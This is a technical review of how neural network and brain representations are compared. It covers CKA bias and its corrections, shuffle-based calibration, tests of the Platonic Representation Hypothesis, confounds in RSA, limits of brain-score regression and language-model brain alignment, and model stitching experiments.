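Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the bias also distorts scores between systems that do have something in common. In their model, each system's units mix a shared signal with noise of their own. If the shared signal accounts for half the variance, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 100 inputs and 10,000 units, the same calculation as above gives 0.993, compared with 0.990 for unrelated noise. A significance test might detect that difference, but a reader could not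 infer from 0.993 that the true similarity was 0.25.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the problem, the remedy is to leave it out. Write $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ for the two tables with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones. Debiased CKA replaces the numerator of CKA with

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

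and divides by the square root of H(K,K) times H(L,L). The second and third terms do the centring. For unrelated data, H averages exactly zero, so the score is close to zero and can be slightly negative.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tested standard and debiased CKA by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 units. Standard CKA should rise from about 0.07 to about 0.71 over that range, according to the formula above. It did rise steeply with the number of units, while debiased CKA stayed near zero.

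The researchers then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. They used functional MRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Standard CKA rose from the classifiers' early layers to their late ones, which could easily be mistaken for a finding about the brain. But it rose in the same way after the researchers shuffled the recordings to pair each brain response with the wrong photograph. With the MEG data, the real and shuffled scores were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the real MRI data, but it showed no alignment for the MEG data.

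Kornblith and colleagues had already included the correction in an updated version of the 2019 paper that popularized CKA. Murphy and colleagues found that some later publications still used the standard version, and that several studies using CKA to compare networks with brains, or to train networks to be more brain-like, did not specify which version they used.

### Comparing a score with shuffled data

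Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each measure. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure called null calibration that works for any of them:

1. Compute the score s for the real pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the two systems' responses no longer belong to the same inputs, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 to 500 times.
3. Sort the real score and all the shuffled scores, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold, τ. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and the threshold is the 191st from the bottom.
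4. Set the calibrated score to zero if s is no higher than τ. Otherwise rescale it so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

In the example with a true similarity of 0.25, using the average chance score as τ would return exactly 0.25. The real threshold is a little higher than the average, so the calibrated score is a little lower than 0.25. On simulated data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

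Calibration can also correct for the search over layers. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models should correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 chances for a high score by luck, and two with 60 layers each give 3,600. Calibrating each pair of layers and then taking the maximum still leaves an inflated score, because the search happens after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute the scores for all pairs, and record the highest. They repeat this to get a set of shuffled maxima, which the real maximum has to exceed.

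Some measures don't need the correction for width. In the simulations, the chance score for RSA with Spearman's correlation stayed near zero however wide the representations were. This form of RSA leaves out the diagonal, and the correlation subtracts the average distance. The version of RSA that is mathematically identical to CKA has the same bias as CKA. Procrustes similarity also rises with width.

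### Do networks converge on one model of reality?

These corrections matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It is the idea that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. Part of the evidence was that larger language models had higher similarity scores with vision models. But larger models usually have wider layers and more of them, so their scores would tend to rise even if their representations didn't become more alike.

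Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia, giving the images to vision models and the texts to language models. They paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 model pairs. The number of units ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. For each measure, they calculated how strongly a model pair's score correlated with the capability of its language model.

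| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last two rows use mutual nearest neighbours, a measure that Huh and colleagues had also used. For each input, the researcher lists the k closest inputs in each representation, and the score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. With n inputs, the score expected by chance is k/(n−1), or about 1 per cent for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. This chance level doesn't depend on the number of units.

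Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence in global structure largely disappears after calibration, while agreement about which inputs are neighbours remains. They propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on these neighbour relationships. "Largely disappears" is a little strong for linear CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remains, but it fits debiased CKA well. All 204 model pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the dispute is only about whether similarity grows with capability.

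The Platonic hypothesis also still has some support. Gröger and colleagues describe their proposal as a refinement of it, since representations that match completely must also have the same neighbours. Someone who read the original claim as being about neighbours could accept every number in the table.

### Who is near whom, or how near?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that CKA and the nearest-neighbour measure differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on numerical values, whereas the neighbour measure covers only close pairs and ignores how close they are. The contrast in the table could come from either difference.

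To separate them, You and colleagues used a measure based on the minimum spanning tree, which covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances in the score. The tree is the set of n−1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and the score is the share of links that two representations' trees have in common. They kept the same 204 pairs of models and the same calibration, including the correction for searching layers. Tree overlap generally increased with capability, as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

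This is evidence against a purely local interpretation, but the tree is only partly a global measure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. The two measures would therefore be correlated even if the long links in the trees had nothing in common. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

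They then required distances to agree as well. Each shared link got a weight that depended on the mismatch between its lengths in the two representations, $d_X$ and $d_Y$, after each representation's distances had been put on a common scale:

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here τ sets the tolerance for differences in length and is unrelated to the threshold in null calibration. A link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent keeps 91 per cent of its weight when τ = 1, 39 per cent when τ = 0.1, and almost none when τ = 0.01.

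| Tolerance τ | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter requirement has to lower the score, so the drop alone proves little. Scores also rose less with capability as the tolerance became stricter, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and text models. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, and much less on the distances between them.

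How much less depends on how precise the claim needs to be. If every shared link had the same mismatch, keeping 85.6 per cent of the score at τ = 1 would mean that the lengths differed by about 17 per cent. That could count as fairly good agreement, although distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway. Gröger and colleagues based their own claim about distances on a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs. Its raw scores were near 1 and its calibrated scores near 0. These scores are weaker evidence, because under such a narrow measure almost every input counts as similar only to itself, which leaves little chance of detecting agreement.

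The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the metric. On the same models and Wikipedia pairs, convergence as capability increases is strong if researchers count shared neighbours, weak or absent if they use calibrated CKA, and intermediate if they count neighbours but also require rough agreement on distance. None of these results shows why the models represent particular inputs as neighbours.

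### Different features with the same geometry

Shuffling tests whether two systems' responses to the same inputs are related at all, but it can't show that the relation comes from a shared feature. Suppose that in a set of photographs the shiny objects are round and the matt ones are angular. A system that represents only shininess and another that represents only shape would then place the same objects close together. Their RSA score would be high, far above the scores for shuffled data.

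In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect and demonstrate it in four simulations. The simplest uses two clusters of 50 points on a plane. The similarity of two points depends on the distance between them in one system, and on the angle between them as seen from the origin in the other. When the clusters are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters are both far apart and in different directions, so the two systems' tables are highly correlated. When the centres are (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters are still far apart but lie in the same direction, and the correlation is low. The correlation changes even though the systems stay the same, and Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the inputs a modulation effect.

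The second simulation used image classifiers and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. One network was trained on the ordinary photographs. Others were trained on copies with one altered pixel, whose position indicated the category. These networks classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and did no better than chance when it was absent. The network trained on ordinary photographs did not use the pixel.

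In one condition, the researchers searched for ten pixel positions whose distances from one another had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the distances between categories in the normal network. If the network represented ships and aeroplanes similarly, their pixels were close together. In the other two conditions, the correlation was near zero or negative. The researchers tried ten arrangements in each condition. They computed RSA from responses to 50 test images in the last convolutional layer, which filters the image just before the final classification stages.

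With the matching arrangement, the score between the pixel network and the normal network was close to that between two normal networks, but with the other arrangements it was much lower. On images without the pixel, all the pixel networks scored low. A researcher who tested only on images with the pixel would have concluded that two networks relying on entirely different evidence had nearly the same representations.

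The third simulation replaced the normal network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, which had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. This time a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels revealed each image's category, and the patch networks started from random weights, so they could not have kept useful features from earlier training. When the patch positions matched the geometry of the monkeys' responses, the patch networks scored as high on RSA as a network trained on natural photographs. The main comparison used average distances between categories, only 28 numbers for eight categories, but the full table of 3,200 images gave similar results.

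The choice of test images also changed how the networks ranked. The normal network was clearly the most similar to the monkeys' cortex when the images had no patches, but when they did, the network that used only patch position was equally similar.

These arrangements are contrived, because the researchers tuned the positions to the geometry they wanted to imitate, and the monkeys never saw the patches. The fourth simulation avoids part of this problem. It used human brain data and 92 test images from the well-known comparison of human and monkey cortex. The images fall into six categories: human and animal faces, human and animal bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels by hand, without using the brain data. They put pixels for living things closer to each other than to those for objects, and pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies.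 Across five such arrangements, the networks matched the human data as well as a network trained on natural photographs did. With randomly placed pixels, the score was significantly lower.

A feature can produce a brain-like RSA score just by being more similar between closely related categories than between distant ones, and many ordinary features probably do. Dogs and cats, for example, are more alike than dogs and aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as in shape. Dujmović and colleagues call mistaken inferences from RSA "probable", but the simulations better support "plausible" because, as the researchers acknowledge, they don't identify a confound behind any published score.

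Some researchers defend RSA on the philosophical ground that a representation is nothing more than a pattern of similarities, so two systems with the same pattern represent the world alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the pattern changes with the images, and that this view ignores questions psychologists want to answer, such as whether a visual system recognizes objects by shininess or by shape. If a concept is a distinction that a system uses, the pixel network and the normal network also use different concepts, since removing the pixel disables the pixel network and doesn't affect the normal one.

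### Which controls work

Debiasing removes the effect of width from CKA. Shuffling does the same for other measures, and also corrects for the search over layers if the researcher repeats the whole search on every shuffle. Ordinary shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable, which they aren't if they come in groups, such as several photographs of one object. In that case, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffles, for example to within groups.

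Shuffling within categories would also catch the simplest kind of confound. A network that responds only to a pixel shared by a whole category treats all images in that category nearly alike, so the shuffle would hardly change its score. This would show that the match doesn't go beyond category membership. The test would miss features that also vary together within categories, such as shininess and roundness.

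Other standard controls are less useful. Testing on held-out images doesn't help if they come from the same collection, because they contain the same confound. Researchers can balance a confounding feature across categories or remove its effect by regression, but only if they know what it is. Natural photographs have too many features to check, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely eliminates unknown confounds in such data. They also recommend using several similarity measures, which protects against results that depend on one formula. But if shininess and shape produce the same distances, CKA and Procrustes scores will be as high as RSA scores.

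Changing the images can help test what a match depends on. A researcher who suspects that it depends on shape can make pictures in which shape and shininess vary independently, and check whether the score stays high. Researchers can also search for "controversial stimuli", images for which two models make conflicting predictions. Both approaches need a specific rival explanation or model, so they can rule out only the alternatives that someone has thought of. A high score on a fixed set of natural photographs can't rule out the rest.

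## What follows when a model's activations linearly predict brain activity?

Unrelated noise can reach a CKA of 0.99, but linear regression avoids this problem when researchers test it on new stimuli, because weights fitted to noise fail to predict the new responses. This is one reason neuroscientists often use linear predictivity to decide which artificial network best models a brain area. A high score shows that the network carries information related to the recorded activity. It is harder to establish whether the network computes that information as the brain does, and the most direct tests replace the brain with a system that researchers already understand.

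### From regression weights to a brain score

As before, X holds the brain responses and Y the activity of one network layer. The weights that the researcher fits on the training stimuli are

$$\hat B=\arg\min_B\;\|X-YB\|_F^2+\lambda\|B\|_F^2$$

The researcher chooses the strength of the penalty, λ, by splitting the training stimuli again. In Han, Poggio and Cheung's version (*System Identification of Neural Systems*, 2023), each recorded neuron's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual responses to the held-out stimuli. A layer's score is the median over neurons, and the network's score is that of its best layer.

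Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because a brain never responds to a stimulus in exactly the same way twice. Researchers therefore repeat stimuli, estimate the highest correlation that the noise allows, and divide the model's raw correlation by this noise ceiling. With a correlation of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.5, the reported score is 0.8.

The approach became influential after Yamins and colleagues showed in 2014 that networks trained only to recognize objects could predict responses in higher visual cortex, whose neurons had been hard to describe in other ways. Brain-Score, a benchmark that Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks networks by how well they predict shared recordings from several visual areas of the primate brain.

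Han and colleagues tested 15 networks on Brain-Score and found mostly tiny differences. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.016 for inferior temporal cortex and just over 0.02 for the visual areas V2 and V4. V1 was the only area where one group stood out, and the networks in that group have a first stage designed to mimic known properties of V1. The 15 networks included convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and transformers, which let distant parts of an image interact directly. Either these very different designs model the visual cortex about equally well, or the score can't distinguish between them.

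### Why a richer network can predict more

Linear predictivity measures how well a network's activations predict brain activity, not the reverse, so representing features that the brain area does not represent doesn't lower the network's score. It may even raise the score, because the regression can use a larger variety of features.

Suppose that stimuli vary in two independent features, each present half the time, and that a neuron fires when exactly one of them is present. A network layer has four units, each active for a different combination of the features. The sum of two of these units predicts the neuron perfectly, even on new stimuli. Other weighted sums would predict a neuron that follows a different rule, such as firing only when both features are present, so the layer gets an R² of 1 for any neuron that depends only on these two features. The "exactly one" neuron, however, predicts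 only a third of the variance in the layer.

Testing on new stimuli doesn't reveal the problem, because the layer does contain the information. But the regression weights, which the researcher fitted to the neuron's responses, do the last step of the computation. Confounded images, such as the shiny round objects that distort RSA results, can also raise the score.

One reason to allow weighted sums is that many researchers assume later brain areas read their inputs in a roughly linear way, as Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla note in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (2025). If that assumption is right, a linear map is a fair test of what a later area could extract, but not of what it does extract or how the information got there. Han and colleagues give the example of a 2021 comparison of models of face responses in inferior temporal cortex. The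 most predictive model was face-modelling software whose operations have no obvious counterpart in neurons and synapses.

### Networks in place of a brain

Han and colleagues tested whether the scores can identify a network's architecture, using artificial networks as targets in place of a brain. They chose six candidates: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network called CORnet-S, a transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining image patches and combining features. Each target had the same architecture as one of the candidates but had started training from different random weights, except the MLP-Mixer target, which was an exact copy of the candidate. They showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects from Brain-Score and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer.

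Identifying a known artificial network by regression is much easier than identifying the brain's architecture from recordings, because the targets have no measurement noise and the right answer is always among the candidates. Regression still identified the wrong architecture for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, though it was right for most layers. For some layers of ResNet18, the best predictor was CORnet-S, a recurrent network, so a researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 had recurrent connections. This mistake matters because a 2019 study argued for recurrent processing in the visual cortex partly because recurrent networks predicted its responses better.

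CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target, although some wrong candidates came close. The margin grew when the researchers used all the units in each target layer, which suggests that recording from more neurons would help.

Nobody expects a candidate model to match a real brain exactly, so the researchers also removed the target's own architecture from the candidates. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, two convolutional and one transformer. The two families did not differ significantly on 10 of the target layers under regression and 15 under CKA. Scores also varied a lot within each family, so in a comparison of one convolutional network with one transformer, either could score higher, depending on which two models are used.

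Photographs and synthetic objects also separated the candidates better than the texture and noise images that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2. Han and colleagues attribute this to the type of image, but some of the difference may come from the size of the sets. There were only 135 texture and noise images, against about 3,000 images in each of the other sets. With 135 inputs and evenly spread activity, two unrelated layers of 3,000 units would get a CKA of about 0.96, so the right candidate could score only slightly higher.

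Han and colleagues offer an optimistic reading, that the scores identify the right network fairly often under ideal conditions, and a pessimistic one, that the scores reveal little about broad design features such as convolution or attention. The pessimistic reading matters more for claims about brains, because researchers usually want to learn about those features.

### How often does the right model win?

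A fairer test would include the noise of real data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, built such a test from human choices, which are easier to simulate than brain recordings. They used the odd-one-out task from the THINGS project, in which people see photographs of three objects and pick the one that fits least with the other two. The dataset has about 4.7 million choices over 1,854 photographs.

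A network can make the same choice if the researcher defines how similar it finds each pair of images. Here Y is the activity of the network's last representational layer, with p units, and W is a p-by-p matrix of weights that the researcher fits to the choices. The similarities, and the probability that image a is the odd one out, are

$$S=(YW)(YW)^\top,\qquad P(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

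Image a is likely to be the odd one out if b and c are similar to each other. The temperature T sets how random the choices are. The test had four steps:

1. Fit W for each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices, and set T so that the network's choices vary as much as people's do. (When 30 people judged the same images, the majority view of 29 of them matched the remaining person's choice only 67.8 per cent of the time.)
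2. Pick one fitted network as the generator and sample artificial choices from it.
3. Fit all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch, including the generator, and test them on choices about new images.
4. Count a success if the generator predicts these choices best.

Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations for each amount of data, using each of 20 networks as the generator 30 times, so guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. With a few thousand artificial choices, the method identified the generator in fewer than 20 per cent of simulations, and with 100,000 choices in fewer than half. Even with 4.2 million choices, the rate stayed below 80 per cent.

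Adding ten more networks lowered the rate to about 70 per cent. In this larger set, the winner matched the generator on broader properties not much more often. It had the same type of training objective 73.7 per cent of the time and belonged to the same family (convolutional or transformer) 70.3 per cent of the time, while random guessing between the two families would be right half the time.

The errors were also systematic. CLIP ResNet-50, a network trained to match images with captions, was often identified as the best model of data that another network had generated. Recovery did not improve when the researchers reduced every network to 500 principal components, which suggests that the errors did not arise because networks with more units had more weights to fit. A better predictor of failure was how much the first fit to human choices had changed the distances between images in the generator.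 That fit made every network's arrangement of images more human-like, so the networks that were least human-like to begin with changed most. Generators whose fitted activity had a high effective dimensionality were also harder to recover.

Restricting W makes it easier to recover the right model but makes predictions worse. With a full matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real human data, and no single network was significantly better than the rest. With fewer free weights, or none, the networks predicted the human data less well but were easier to tell apart. A researcher who picks the method with the highest scores will therefore tend to pick one that is poor at identifying the right model.

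A recovery rate near 80 per cent is far above chance, so the winning score is real evidence about the generator. But this rate required millions of choices and a list of candidates that included the right answer, which no study of real people can guarantee. Avitan and Golan also caution that the severity of the trade-off may be different for brain recordings, which contain many continuous signals at once. They place their work among a growing number of papers that question what alignment scores identify. One of these, by Schaeffer and colleagues, has the title *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*

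### What language models predict

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues extended brain scores to language by comparing 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, scored highest, and in one dataset it explained the variance up to the noise ceiling. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimized for predicting the next word. Untrained models also scored surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture is itself somewhat brain-like.

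In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings, focusing on two brain-imaging experiments in which people read short passages and were scanned once after each sentence. Previous studies had split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain scans taken close together in time tend to be alike whatever the person is reading. A model can therefore predict the response to a test sentence by identifying which passage it comes from.

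To measure the effect, the researchers built a model that contains no information about language. It assigns similar patterns to nearby sentences in a passage and unrelated patterns to sentences in different passages. With random train-test splits, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7 per cent in the second. Keeping each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the layer scores from the two splitting methods.

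Feghhi and colleagues then used only the stricter splits, and added simple features one group at a time. For each group, they calculated how much of GPT2-XL's success the features could account for:

$$\Omega=1-\frac{R^2_{\text{features + GPT2-XL}}-R^2_{\text{features}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}$$

If GPT2-XL adds nothing to the features, Ω is 100 per cent.

| Features, added in turn | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
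|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Word embeddings, one fixed vector per word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Word senses, such as "mouse" the animal or the device | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

For untrained GPT2-XL, sentence length and position alone accounted for 98.4 per cent of the model's ability to predict brain activity in the first experiment and 100 per cent in the second. The untrained network encodes length because one of its early steps gives each word's activity a positive average, and the researchers add up the activity of all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences produce larger totals. These results remove most of the reason for thinking that the architecture is brain-like before training.

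After all these controls, the trained model explains little additional variance. Adding GPT2-XL to the full set of features raised R² from 0.035 to 0.039 in the first experiment and from 0.0576 to 0.0579 in the second. The total R² values are also small, which is easy to miss when a paper reports only the share of explainable variance that a model explains.

However, the controls differ in significance. If a match between a model and the brain depends on sentence length, we learn nothing interesting from it about how the brain understands language. A match that depends on word embeddings is more informative, because knowing what individual words mean is part of understanding language. It is evidence that the model and the brain share information about words, though it doesn't support claims about how the brain combines words into sentences. When several correlated features explain the same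 variance in brain activity, that overlap also can't show which of them the brain responds to.

The other two datasets gave even less support. In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, each word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6 per cent of the trained model's success. GPT2-XL predicted brain scans of people listening to stories no better than chance once the researchers stopped splitting the data at random.

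The same group has since extended the analysis to more models and methods in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that random splits contributed to influential but false findings, and that how researchers extract a model's activity can favour some types of model over others. They also report that, on the datasets they studied, word position and word rate predict brain activity about as well as trained language models do.

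Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, responded to the preprint of that paper and agreed about the random splits. With proper splits, the original datasets no longer support two central claims from 2021: that models like GPT outperform models that also use later words, and that better next-word prediction goes with better brain prediction. But Nastase warned against dismissing the whole research programme. Nastase quickly checked some familiar papers, admittedly a biased sample, and found that most had tested on continuous blocks of data or entirely new stimuli. Some had also controlled for word rate since 2016. The link between next-word prediction and brain prediction has also appeared in much larger datasets, including one with scans of 100 people. The published version of the preprint acknowledges that many studies avoid these errors.

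That division seems fair. The critics have refuted particular results, and Feghhi and colleagues themselves say that the advantage of complex models might be larger in datasets with more recordings per person. The surviving results show that language models predict something real in brain activity, but each study needs its own controls to establish what it is.

Parra (2026) tries to answer the objections in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reporting that the correlations remain when the number of dimensions is reduced and that they are specific to models trained on human language. Sentence length and position alone can't easily explain this specificity, since even an untrained network encodes both, but word meanings still could.

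*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* reports an experiment that goes beyond correlation. Researchers trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while staying good at modelling language, then compared them with matched models on more than 200 language tasks. The altered models did substantially worse. So the information that predicts brain activity seems useful to the models, though the brain may use it differently.

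*Linguistics and human brain*, a July 2026 review, finds that studies still typically use prediction accuracy as their main measure, and warns that models can predict brain activity accurately through surface statistics about words. *Back to the Feature* recommends examining which dimensions of a model's activity produce the match, because a single score doesn't show them.

### Is a predictive model an explanation?

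Defenders of brain scores can point out that prediction on new stimuli is a necessary test, because a network that cannot predict how a brain area responds to new images, even after allowing for noise and a flexible mapping, is missing something about that area. Han and colleagues accept this, and call ranking models by their agreement with brain recordings a first step. The argument is a better reason to reject models with low scores than to believe in those with high ones.

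The philosopher Rosa Cao and the computational neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, who led the 2014 study of higher visual cortex, defend the stronger claim that some deep networks are already mechanistic explanations of object recognition. For a model to be a mechanistic explanation, its parts must correspond to parts of the brain, and the dependencies between the model's parts must correspond to causal relations in the brain. The model can still leave out a lot of detail. Biologists explain protein synthesis with the scheme "DNA to RNA to protein", which omits almost all the chemistry, and a network that omits the details of neurons could explain vision in the same way. The network can also be run, so anyone can check that the proposed parts are enough to recognize objects.

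Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, accepts that explanations can be abstract but denies that similarity scores establish the mapping between model and brain. The argument concerns representational similarity analysis (RSA), where distance can be measured by correlation, which ignores the overall level of activity in a brain area, or by Euclidean distance, which counts it. The two measures therefore imply different mechanisms, which differ in whether later areas use the overall level.

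A brain-imaging study of an area that responds to faces shows that the choice of similarity measure can affect the conclusion. It compared the hypothesis that neurons there prefer one view of a face with the hypothesis that they respond alike to mirror-image views. The data favoured the first hypothesis when similarity was measured by correlation, but fitted both equally well when it was measured by Euclidean distance. Grujičić objects that researchers rarely check which measure captures what the brain uses to recognize objects.

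The objection applies at least as strongly to regression, because applying an invertible linear map to the network's units doesn't change how well they predict the brain, apart from the effect of the penalty. A network with separate units for faces, places and food might predict the brain as well as one that mixes all three in every unit. If the mechanism includes what individual neurons respond to, regression can't identify it.

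Human visual cortex has a ventral stream associated with recognizing objects, a dorsal stream associated with guiding actions, and a lateral stream associated with motion and social information. Marvi and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs score highly on all three under both regression and RSA, which is odd for areas with such different functions.

The researchers instead broke down the activity of each stream and each network into 20 non-negative components, which tends to find small groups of units with similar preferences. They then compared how often each pair of images most strongly activated the same component. On this measure, the networks matched the ventral stream clearly and the other two streams much less. The result depends on the assumption that these components are the relevant parts of the brain. This assumption has some biological support, because a neuron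 receives input from only a small fraction of the neurons in an earlier area.

For language, it is uncertain even which parts to compare. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that vision researchers already knew the order of processing stages in the ventral stream, so they could check whether early and late network layers matched early and late brain areas. Nobody knows the stages of language processing well enough for a similar check, so there is no agreed standard for a successful mapping.

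Some neuroscientists prefer to use networks as model organisms, as The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* recommends. On this view, a network is useful because researchers can alter it and see what changes, much as they do with laboratory animals. It can suggest hypotheses without being an explanation itself. Han and colleagues propose stimuli that test one such hypothesis at a time. For example, researchers could check whether two distant parts of an image affect each other's processing, which should happen in a densely connected network but not in one whose units each receive input from only a small patch.

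## What does it show when two networks can be stitched together?

Linear regression can predict most of a system's activity and still miss the small part that its output depends on. Stitching tests the output directly. If the receiver still performs its task with the sender's activity, the receiver can use what the sender represents. Recent experiments show that this doesn't imply that the two networks represent the same information, though researchers have often concluded that it does.

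### The case for stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to find out whether apparent differences between networks are real. They called two representations equivalent if a simple map turns one into the other, and tested this by joining parts of different convolutional networks. If the joined network classified images as well as the originals, they took the two representations to capture the same visual information.

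Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Most combinations performed almost as well as the receiving network on its own, and the worst kept 80 per cent of that network's accuracy.

In the same year, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, defined a stitching penalty, the error that the best stitch adds:

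$$\text{penalty}=\min_s\,\text{error}(g\circ s\circ f)-\text{error}(\text{whole receiver})$$

The penalty was at most 3 percentage points between networks with different random starts, and at most 5 between networks trained with and without labels. Layers from a network with more training data, more units or longer training improved the weaker network they were stitched into. Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, as all happy families are alike in Tolstoy's novel.

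They also argued that stitching has advantages over CKA. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can give those units zero weight. A penalty of 3 percentage points is also easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.9. To check that the stitch wasn't solving the task by itself, they replaced the sender with an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially at late layers.

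### What the stitch has to deliver

A stitch trained on the task only has to produce the right final answers. Suppose that the sender's activity forms ten tight clusters, one per class, with centres $a_1,\dots,a_{10}$, and that $b_1,\dots,b_{10}$ are activity patterns that the receiver's late layers label as classes 1 to 10. If no centre is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), there is a linear stitch with a constant term for which

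$$s(a_i)=b_{\pi(i)}\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,10$$

whatever pairing π of clusters with classes the experimenter chooses. Ten centres need only nine dimensions for this, and most layers have far more. Whether the sender formed its clusters by colour, shape or sound makes no difference.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested how far this freedom goes using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds added. They trained one network to name the digit while the background colour varied at random, so it had to use shape. They trained another to name the colour while the digits varied at random. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, and trained and tested the stitch on images in which each digit always had its own background colour.

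The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network at every layer tested. Stitching before the first block of layers raised accuracy from 97.8 to 99.9 per cent. The two networks are compatible by the usual standard, even though one had learned to use colour and the other shape.

This result might arise because the colour network's layers still pass on the digit's shape, which that network never uses but the receiver could. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They stitched a sender trained on plain patches of colour to a receiver trained on greyscale digits, which was 99.0 per cent accurate. They trained and tested the stitch on colour patches alone, with each colour standing for a digit, and accuracy was 100 per cent at every layer. The stitch probably didn't create any shapes either, at least in early layers, because it applies the same linear map at every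 position and a flat patch of colour produces nearly the same activity everywhere except at the edges. The receiver must therefore have been classifying activity as a 7 even when it was quite unlike the activity a 7 usually produces.

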